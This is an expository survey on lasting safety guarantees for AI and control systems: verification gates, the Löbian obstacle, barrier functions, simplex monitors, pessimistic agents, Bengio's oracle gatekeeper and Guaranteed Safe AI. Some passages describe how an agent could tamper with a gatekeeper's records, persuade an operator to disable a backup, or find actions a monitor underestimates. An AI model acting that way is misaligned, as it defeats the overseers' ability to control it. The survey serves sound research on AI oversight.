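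Shrinking the risk can also stop a system from improving. One kind of gate Scrivens studies is a classifier, which guesses from a proposed change's features whether it is safe. Since safe and unsafe changes can look alike, a stricter classifier also rejects more of the safe ones. Scrivens proved that if the chance of accepting an unsafe change falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖ, with *p* greater than 1, then under some conditions on how the two groups overlap, the expected number of safe changes accepted is finite, so the system eventually stops changing. The theorem does not cover some schedules that fall only just fast enough for their sum to be finite, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*).

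The loss is large over limited periods too. If the false-acceptance rates for a million proposals add up to 1, and the features of safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation, the best possible classifier accepts only about 87 of every million safe changes. A sound verifier that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts 500,000 per million and uses none of the risk budget. However, its risk is zero only relative to its specification and world model. If the model has a constant chance of being wrong at each step, the total risk is still infinite.

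### Learning by trying everything

A system that learns has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one demanding standard of learning makes disaster almost unavoidable.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns reinforcement learners, programs that repeatedly choose an action and receive an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. They allow environments to contain traps, which an agent can never escape, whereas much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. An agent in a trap can still count as optimal, because nothing else it could do there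 would be better.

They proved that any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to bring about its destruction, a state they call incapacitated. The theorem also applies to events that hurt people, such as the agent poisoning a reservoir.

The proof relies on the fact that past experience never rules out a surprise. If an agent tries a dangerous routine ten times and then never again, it would fall far short of the optimum in a possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but where the eleventh try brings the highest reward forever. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore try every routine infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If a routine causes the event with probability at least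 ε each time, the chance of avoiding the event through *k* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero. The risks have no finite sum because the risk of each try never falls below ε.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the highest reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring. The assumption matters little, because the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues describe try everything even if the environment does offer a heaven.

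The title of Cohen and colleagues' paper is a little stronger than its theorem, because an event can become "inaccessible" without the agent being incapacitated. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed routine has at least a fixed chance of causing it. If engineers keep improving a reservoir's defences until the chance of poisoning it approaches zero, the poisoning becomes inaccessible, although the agent keeps all its other abilities. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event may become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that don't amount to incapacity.

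This result shows that no agent can both be optimal in the long run in every computable environment and be sure of never causing a disaster that stays within its reach. It doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the first goal. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable description of its surroundings, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues work through a simplified case with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps choosing the first action and never finds out whether the second starts to give a reward.

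Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. They proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero. But the proof doesn't guarantee performance above the mentor's level, and safe exploration depends on the mentor avoiding disasters.

### The Löbian obstacle

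An AI that rewrites itself hands its work to a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that agents that act only on proofs face a logical difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, so it can't check those actions one at a time. It needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only if *T* proves them safe. This argument assumes that whatever *T* proves to be safe really is safe. Since the agent may use only *T*,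 it has to prove that assumption from *T*.

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this impossible. It states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*. Let *P* be the statement that a certain action is safe. If *T* proved this implication for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. If *T* proves only true statements, it therefore can't prove the implication for every action, and the agent can't approve its successor.

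The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms if *T* consists of those axioms plus the statement that everything they prove is true. That successor can approve one of its own in the same way only if the next one's axioms are weaker still. An engineer who wants ten generations, or any other finite number, can start with that many layers of this kind, but an endless line of successors would use up any finite number of layers.

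Löb's theorem also rules out only unlimited self-certification, in which each agent must justify its successor from its own axioms. Someone with stronger axioms can still certify the agents. Standard set theory, for example, proves that everything the usual axioms of arithmetic prove about whole numbers is true. An engineer who accepts set theory can therefore prove that an endless line of agents using those axioms will act safely, as long as each one follows the rule and "safe" can be expressed as a statement of arithmetic. The first agent can't reproduce this proof, so the engineer would have to build in permission to create such successors.

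Another partial solution replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent does not prefer to modify that later self. It sketches proofs that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

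The simplest of these proofs is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, in a world where rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. This agent gains nothing from self-modification, but it also makes no later decisions that it would need to trust. A more realistic proof covers an agent that decides what to do as each situation comes up. In this proof, each modification may change only one response, a restriction that Demski and colleagues call "obviously severe". The agent must also estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it already knew what they would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

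Even a proof without these assumptions would show only that the agent does not want to change, and an agent with harmful goals could be just as stable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the obstacle by giving up the endless guarantee and requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon.

### Whether a safe system stays safe after it changes

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if self-modification will preserve a program's safety. The proof represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. The rule preserves a program's safety if the next version is safe exactly when the current one is. Gumbau Mezquita proved that no algorithm can determine whether safety is preserved for every program if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions.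 Rice's theorem applies because preserving safety is itself a property of a program's behaviour.

One of Gumbau Mezquita's two broader conclusions is that no algorithm can determine whether a system will be safe after its next change, even if we know that it is safe now. This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs whose current safety is unknown, and all the difficulty may come from them. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so if we know that a program is safe now, we also know that its next version won't be.

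Some other modification rules do justify the conclusion. Suppose a system is safe if it replies "off" to input 0, and the rule changes it so that, on input 0, it runs its old code on input 1 before replying "off". The next version is then safe only if the old code finishes on input 1. An algorithm that could predict this for every currently safe system would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

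Lasting certification does not always require a system to stop changing what it computes, contrary to the other conclusion, because developers can choose an update rule that never makes a safe system unsafe. A program that adds one verified answer to a table each night will keep changing forever, and every version will be as safe as the last. The next section covers proofs that use invariants to establish this kind of safety. Gumbau Mezquita also states that the theorem does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. It shows that prediction cannot work for every program under some rules, so developers can still use other rules.

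Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor that could audit a general AI would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. This is a fair objection to a supervisor that must judge behaviour unaided. But if the first AI has to supply a proof with each change, the supervisor can be a small proof checker that stays the same while the AI changes.

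In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied a gate of this sort, which accepts or rejects each proposed update. They proved that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Using the same trick as Turing's proof, they showed how to construct, for any such gate, an update that performs well only if the gate rejects it. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help, even if people tolerate a wrong verdict up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the update harder to find, but the update still exists.

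A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues proved that it must miss infinitely many of them. They also describe a gate that neither accepts a false improvement nor misses a real one, but only on a more limited question. It runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time and compares their scores within that time, so it gives no assurance about what a candidate does afterward.

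### When the specification no longer expresses what people need

That loss can build up over many updates. Moser and colleagues give an example in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Imagine a system that can solve 100 tasks, but works too slowly to finish any of them within the test's time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task and unable to do another. After 50 updates, the measured score has risen to 50, while the true score, the number of tasks the system can solve, has fallen from 100 to 50. The gate made no error about the measured score, and nobody was trying to fool it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

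A specification can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. The controller described earlier keeps the water in its tank between levels 1 and 12. Suppose the town later connects its fire hydrants to the tank and needs a reserve of at least 4. The controller still meets the specification "the level never passes 12", and the proof is still valid, but a fire may break out when the tank is nearly empty. Similarly, the travel agent is allowed to send a family's passport only to the consulate. If the specification identifies the consulate by its address, and the consulate moves, the agent can obey the rule and send the passport to a stranger.

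Such failures are harder to notice than errors in a world model. If the inflow in the model is at most 1 and a gauge reads 1.5, the operators know that the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts of the world model while the system runs, to catch such errors. But no gauge reading can show that the rule "the level never passes 12" is wrong, because the rule doesn't describe what the town needs. Somebody has to compare it with the town's present needs.

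Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, and the highest level encodes everything people might want in every context. Only such a specification could never go out of date, and nobody knows how to write one. They also mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. That definition could keep up with changing circumstances, but the verifier would then need a world model that predicts those people's judgements. The risk of an outdated rule would be replaced by the risk that the model predicts wrongly, which counts towards ε.

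The specification also can't simply adapt to the system. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a safety criterion that changed to match whatever the system did would approve everything. People have to revise the specification, and each revision needs a new proof. This also creates a weakness, because anyone who can update the specification can relax it.

No theorem shows that every specification must go out of date. Specifications need continuing review, and how often depends on how quickly people's needs change. If a specification has a 2% chance each year of no longer expressing what people need, the chance that it is still adequate falls below one half after 35 years without a review. A rule about the water level in one tank may last as long as the tank, but a rule against giving harmful advice could go out of date much sooner, because whether advice is harmful depends on changing facts about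 medicine, law and the people who ask for it.

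## Theorems that give lasting guarantees under assumptions

Risk adds up over time only if each step brings new risk. Some proofs show that a system never leaves a safe region, so a short argument covers unlimited time. Others show that the total risk stays below a fixed number however long the system runs. Researchers first proved both kinds of result for machines that follow known rules, and have since looked for similar results about agents that learn.

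### Invariants and barrier functions

Invariants cover endlessly many steps by induction: if one holds at the start and every step preserves it, it never fails. In the water tank described earlier, the level never passes 12, but induction can't establish this directly. A tank at level 12 with the valve open and no order to close it satisfies the property and breaks it a moment later. The proof needs a stronger property that also keeps track of the valve:

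- While the valve is open and no closing order is pending, the level is at most 10.
- While a closing order will take effect in *t* units of time, the level is at most 12 − *t*.
- While the valve is closed, the level is at most 12.

The controller orders the valve to close at level 10, when *t* is 2, so the level equals 12 − *t*. The level then rises by as much as *t* falls. The valve reopens only after the level has dropped to 5, well below 10. The tank therefore always satisfies this property, which implies that the level never passes 12. Such an invariant is easy to check, but somebody has to find it first.

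With a barrier function, the search is for a formula that assigns a number to every state and makes that number negative in every unsafe state. The proof then shows that a state with a non-negative number can never lead to one with a negative number.

Suppose a greenhouse controller halves the deviation *x* from the target temperature every hour, while the weather adds a push *d* between −1 and 1 degree. The next deviation is *x*/2 + *d*. The plants survive if the temperature stays within 2 degrees of the target, so we can use the margin, 2 − |*x*|, as the barrier function. At a deviation of 1.5, the margin is 0.5. The worst weather takes the deviation to 1.75, which leaves a margin of 0.25. In general, the new margin is at least 2 − (|*x*|/2 + 1), which is half the old one. A margin that starts non-negative therefore never becomes negative, so plants that start within 2 degrees of the target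 are safe forever.

The result changes if the plants can tolerate a deviation of only 1.5 degrees. If the push is above 0.97 for three hours in a row, the temperature leaves this band wherever it started. If every push between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of this happening in any given three hours is about one in 300,000. Because that chance never shrinks, the plants eventually die.

In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) proved a theorem about systems with known, continuous dynamics and a bounded safe region. The disturbances must be independent, follow the same distribution at every step, and be able to come close to any value within known limits. Such a system has some chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set of states that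 no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a set, the system will eventually leave the safe region with probability 1, even if the risk at each step is small.

Wu and colleagues use this theorem to split the proof into two parts. They compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the limits on the disturbances, without knowing how likely each disturbance is. They then use samples of real disturbances to bound the risk that a system starting outside this set fails before reaching it. All the risk falls in that finite period. The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, the system has at least a 95% probability of staying safe forever".

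The critical assumption is that the disturbances are limited. If the weather could occasionally change the temperature by any amount, the greenhouse would have no robust invariant set, however wide the band.

### Supermartingales

A system can also stay safe forever with high probability if it tends to move away from danger. For example, suppose a cart on an endless track starts 10 steps from an edge, and at each turn moves one step away with probability 2/3 or one step towards it with probability 1/3. If the cart's score is (1/2)ʰ when it is *h* steps from the edge, the score is 1/1,024 at the start and 1 at the edge.

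A step away from the edge halves the score and a step towards it doubles the score, so the expected next score is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1 times the present one. A quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its present value is called a supermartingale. The score at the edge is 1, so if the cart had more than a 1/1,024 chance of ever getting there, the expected score would at some point exceed its starting value of 1/1,024, which is impossible. The chance that the cart ever reaches the edge is therefore less than 0.1%, however long it runs.

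If we add a wall 20 steps from the edge, a cart at the wall stays where it is when it tries to move away. The expected score at the wall then rises by a third, which is only about three ten-millionths. Even this small increase removes the lasting guarantee, because the bound on the risk becomes 1/1,024 plus three ten-millionths for every turn. That is about 0.4% after 10,000 turns and 32% after a million. The cart is certain to fall eventually, since 20 moves towards the edge in a row are always possible. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) has a similar allowance for increases and extends its bound to unlimited time when the allowance is zero.

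A system may be safe even if nobody has found a barrier function or supermartingale to certify it. For some systems, though, such a certificate must exist. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves this, under certain assumptions, for systems that reach a target while avoiding danger with a stated probability from every point of a bounded starting region. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) shows that, for safety over a limited period, a polynomial certificate exists if the system is safe with some margin and meets some conditions on its noise and the shape of the safe region. A certificate that exists may still be hard to find. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) train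 neural networks to serve as certificates, an approach that a later section covers.

### Checking only whether a backup could recover

We could write down equations for the greenhouse, but nobody can do that for the behaviour of a large neural network. The simplex architecture doesn't require it. It pairs an advanced controller, which may be an AI, with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. A monitor checks only whether the backup could still recover if it took over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version that checks at least two steps ahead, to leave time to switch.

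Suppose an AI runs the water tank and chooses to keep the valve open. The backup can keep the water from rising above level 12 if it orders the valve to close at level 10 or below. At level 8, two more steps would take the water to 10, where the backup could still recover, so the AI stays in control. At level 9, two more steps would take it to 11, too high for the backup to recover. The monitor therefore lets the current step finish and hands control to the backup at level 10, and the water peaks at 12.

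The proof is also by induction, with the invariant that the backup can recover. Each check establishes that the backup could recover from the state after next, so if a check fails, the system can still switch to the backup in a state that the previous check approved. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it still holds if developers retrain or replace the AI, or if the AI rewrites itself. Developers therefore don't need to predict what a self-modifying program will become.

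The proof needs a backup that is safe from every recoverable state, a monitor that never underestimates what can happen in the next two steps, and a switch that works. A weak backup also restricts the AI. If the valve took 5 units to close, the backup would have to take over at level 7.

For a general-purpose AI, the main difficulty is that many actions have no backup. Nobody can unsend a message that reveals a secret, and two steps may be too few to see that advice will do harm. The AI may also be able to weaken the backup, for example by persuading an operator to disable the valve. The proof covers such actions only if the world model includes them.

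### Guarantees that expire

Another way to protect a long run, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to deploy a system for a limited term and renew the term only if the system passes verification again. The proof for each term must show that the system is safe throughout and can enter a safe mode when the term ends.

Dividing a guarantee into shorter terms reduces the total risk only if someone uses the renewals to collect new evidence. Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound, a system that makes one decision per second with an ε of one in a million has a minimum confidence of 99.6% for an hour and 92% for a day. Twenty-four consecutive one-hour guarantees multiply to the same 92%.

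For example, the ageing tank valve would let the water reach the rim after ten years. An inspector who measures its delay every year can approve nine one-year terms and must refuse the tenth. The inspector only has to assume that the delay won't grow by more than a tenth of a unit before the next inspection, not that the valve never ages. Each renewal is also a chance to check whether the specification still expresses what people need.

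A term can't be as short as the verifier would like, because the next proof must be ready when the term ends. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that the right balance depends on the application. There must also be a safe mode to switch to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road is dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. An AI's actions may also cause harm after the term ends. Code that an AI writes during a one-month term can run for years, so the proof for that month must cover what the code does later.

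### A learner that expects the worst

The proofs so far assume that somebody knows how the environment behaves. A learning agent has to find this out, and, as the previous section explained, an agent that tries everything is likely to meet with disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that avoids anything new unless a mentor does it first.

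The agent starts with a list of possible world models and a degree of belief in each, and it updates those beliefs as it makes observations. To choose an action, it selects models from most to least probable until they account for a share β of its belief, such as 99%. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case expected result across those models. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan is worthless in the worst case.

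Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance that this agent is ever the first to cause an event *E* is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*). Here *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and *c* is the ratio of its initial belief in a more pessimistic model to *w*. The pessimistic model matches the true one until *E* happens, then predicts no further reward. If *w* is one in a thousand and *c* is one in a hundred, the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 1% for all time only if β is at least 99.99999%.

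Until *E* happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the agent's belief in the gloomy model stays at *c* times its belief in the true one. The agent's belief in the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below where it started, because one divided by the current belief behaves like the cart's score and doesn't rise on average. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model always stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes *E* then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

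This works even if nobody has described *E* to the agent or thought of it. Like Mentee, the agent matches its mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often. It can outperform the mentor by choosing more carefully among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to prefer the one with the higher reward.

The bound holds only if the true model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can ensure this by including every model a computer could simulate, but no real computer could then do the calculations. A shorter list is more practical but may leave out the true model. The bound also depends on *c*, which is likely to be tiny for harms that need a long description, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could raise *w*, but this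 would not change *c*.

The theorem also covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor once gives dangerous medical advice, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same. A general-purpose AI would need a mentor who never causes the disasters in question in any field where the AI works.

### Asking for help with unfamiliar cases

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees a case and either acts or consults the mentor. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent never learns what that chance was. The paper compares the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds with the mentor's.

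Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, its chance of catastrophe approaches 100% in some situations, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the cases into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. With a million rounds and 10,000 sections, a wrong action might cause a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average. But an agent that has asked about just 100 sections will guess wrongly in nearly half a million rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is a few in a million.

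The second theorem is positive, but it assumes that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's behaviour. The agent usually does what it has learned, but it asks for help if the case is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar cases keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

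The agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's then approaches zero as *T* grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. Both shrink more slowly as *n*, the number of features that describe a case, increases. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, the extra risk shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the share of rounds with questions like *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2). Over a million rounds with one feature, these factors are 0.01 and 10%. With ten features they are 0.52 and 72%, and the risk factor would take 10⁴² rounds to reach 0.01.

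A longer run carries less risk because an agent that expects one uses a stricter definition of "familiar" from the beginning. The theorem therefore gives a different agent for each length, and the risk does not fall during a run. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, mention a standard method for when the length is unknown, which is to start again with a doubled horizon whenever time runs out. At the rates above, with one feature, each stretch would then carry about 0.79 times the extra risk of the one before. The extra risks of all the stretches would add up to about five times that of the first, so an agent that begins with a long enough stretch can keep its total extra risk small forever.

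The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn rewards in a world where mistakes are permanent. The 2024 paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same cases, but here each faces the consequences of its own actions, so an agent that drives into a ditch is compared with a mentor who is still on the road. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's while it asks questions less and less often. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

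Both papers assume that an action safe in one case is almost as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The second assumption is hard to meet for language. "Delete the temporary files" and "delete the files" differ by one word, and a measure that treats them as similar would let the agent act without asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is a major open problem. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the mentor will eventually cause one, so matching the mentor's record would not prevent catastrophe in the long run.

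### A Bayesian oracle as gatekeeper

Yoshua Bengio has proposed separating the judgement of risk from the agent that acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a gatekeeper that assigns a probability to each of many theories about the world and updates those probabilities. Before the agent acts, the gatekeeper calculates the probability of harm under each plausible theory and blocks the action if the highest result exceeds a threshold.

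A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gatekeeper never underestimates the risk of any action. For example, if the true theory's initial probability is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000.

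The proof uses the same supermartingale as Cohen and Hutter's. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that doesn't rise on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, anyone could make an expected profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. Similarly, the belief in the true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its initial value. The true theory therefore almost certainly stays on the plausible list, and while it does, the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true risk.

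This guarantee lasts forever, but it applies to the risk estimates and does not limit the total harm. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of disaster, have a 93% chance of causing one, even if the gatekeeper estimates every risk correctly. To limit the lifetime risk, the threshold would have to shrink over time so that the permitted risks have a finite sum. But if every useful action carries some risk that doesn't shrink, the gatekeeper will eventually block them all.

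Their experiment shows that caution can reduce reward even over short periods. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns and died if its reward in any turn exceeded a limit. The gatekeeper considered 1,024 possible theories of how the rewards worked. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the gatekeeper did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the theories' predictions but lacked the guarantee.

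An agent might also tamper with the records the gatekeeper learns from. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" make identical predictions until someone falsifies a record, so earlier observations can't distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues point out that the gatekeeper will probably keep both on its list. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt.

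The theorem fails if the true theory is not on the gatekeeper's list at the start. If the tank's inflow is at most 1 in every theory on the list, the gatekeeper will approve actions that are disastrous when a storm pushes the inflow higher. For general-purpose AI, the list would have to include a correct theory of everything relevant to harm, including how people react. Bengio and colleagues hope to relax this requirement with partial theories that cover only what matters to a decision, but leave this as an open problem.

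Bengio calls his plan for building such a system Scientist AI. In an early version described by Dalrymple and colleagues, neural networks would learn to propose theories in proportion to how well the evidence supports them, ideally in a form that people can inspect. More computation would bring the networks closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio has since founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea.

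A trained network only approximates the beliefs the theorem requires, so Scientist AI would offer a converging estimate rather than a proven bound. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates. An agent that searches many possible actions is especially likely to find such actions.

### What has to stay true

A theorem can give a permanent guarantee, but only if its assumptions hold forever. No theorem can establish assumptions such as that a valve will not stiffen or that a mentor will remain reliable.

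All of these methods also need something safe to fall back on, such as a region the system can't leave, a backup controller, a mentor or the option of doing nothing. Wu and colleagues' theorem explains why a fallback matters when disturbances never stop. The fallback must be safe against every disturbance that can occur, or it only delays the failure. Doing nothing is a good fallback for an AI that proposes new chemicals, since a laboratory can wait, but a poor one for an AI that controls a patient's breathing.

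Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. An inspector can time a valve, and a gauge can show that the inflow has passed its limit, so engineers can renew a guarantee while its assumptions still hold. But no instrument shows that the true theory is missing from a gatekeeper's list, or that an agent has mistaken a new kind of case for a familiar one. People may discover such an error only after it has caused harm. The long-run theorems are therefore most useful for systems whose surroundings people can measure and whose failures leave time to switch to a backup. General-purpose AI often meets neither condition, although engineers can sometimes restrict it to tasks that meet both.

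## The engineering proposal: world model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI as a way to get guarantees about AI systems that nobody understands well enough to verify directly. Their plan leaves the AI as it is but lets it take an action only if a verifier can establish, relative to a world model, that the action meets a specification.

The proposal sets a condition for each component. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide collectively. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven limit on the probability of harm. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it can't be exact, should include effects that might not occur rather than miss ones that might. Most objections to the proposal concern the world model.

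### One plan for a power grid

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and names controlling electricity grids as a suitable task. Supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. Suppose a small grid has a gas plant, a wind farm and a battery, and an AI proposes running the gas plant at 80 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. According to the world model, demand will stay between 90 and 110 MW and wind power between 10 and 30 MW. The battery can deliver or absorb up to 25 MW, holds 30 megawatt-hours (MWh) and has room for 30 more. The specification is that supply equals demand throughout the hour.

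The verifier checks the worst case. The gas plant and the battery together must cover demand minus wind, which is between 60 and 100 MW. With the gas plant at 80 MW, the battery never has to deliver or absorb more than 20 MW. Over an hour that is at most 20 MWh, so the battery neither runs out nor fills up. This short argument covers every way demand and wind could vary within their ranges. If the AI had proposed 70 MW, the verifier would have rejected the plan, because a demand of 110 MW with 10 MW of wind would require 30 MW from the battery. Any gas plant setting from 75 to 85 MW passes.

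The gas plant can also break down. Suppose the chance of this is at most one in 10,000 in any hour, and a breakdown causes a blackout. The world model then limits the probability of a breakdown but gives only a range for demand, because nobody claims to know how likely each value is. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian. To handle both kinds, Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function that takes the present state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The verifier has to consider every distribution in the set. Here it would report at least a 99.99% chance that everyone has power for the whole hour. The specification must settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

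In the formal definition, the specification gives each combination of an AI and a world model a score between 0 and 1. The score is capped at 1 so that a system that reaches it gains nothing by pushing further, whereas an AI that tries to maximise profit can always gain more.

After the gate approves a plan, a monitor compares the grid's readings with the world model. If wind power drops to 5 MW, the model is wrong, but at a demand of 100 MW the battery can still cover the 15 MW gap, so the operators learn of the error before anyone loses power. They can then switch to a backup, as in the simplex architecture described earlier. The backup might disconnect factories that have agreed to this in advance.

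### How rigorous each component must be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications, like verifiers, by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Causal models that a machine learned and people can test against their own | Rules in ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret them |
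| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
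| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

A world model at level 5 makes sense because some specifications don't mention the world at all. For example, de Gouw and colleagues proved that the repaired TimSort ends normally on every input, which is true wherever the program runs. A single system can also mix levels. Engineers might describe the grid's sensors at level 5 and its customers at level 2.

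For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 of the ranking described earlier. They set no minimum level for the world model or the specification, but their definition and examples suggest one for each. A specification must be a mathematical description of acceptable effects, which appears to exclude levels 0 to 2. Their central examples of the approach include Bengio's work on a cautious Scientist AI, whose world model they expect to reach level 2, so a machine-learned world model can be enough. A system could therefore qualify with a correct proof about a world model that nobody has proved sound.

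The paper's eight sample applications differ greatly in difficulty. In one, an AI translates software from one programming language to another, and the specification is that both versions do the same thing without certain security flaws. Programmers can already write such a specification for some programs. In another, an AI proposes ways of stabilising the climate, and the specification includes "the health of the ecosystem". This would require agreement on what a healthy ecosystem is and a model of how the whole planet responds to each intervention.

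### Proof as the only path to control

A year before that paper, Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They assume an opponent better than any human at finding weaknesses, so precautions that only make harm difficult would eventually fail. But even such an opponent can't prove a false theorem or do something impossible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that "provable" here means that the laws of physics rule out the harm, not that the evidence would persuade a judge.

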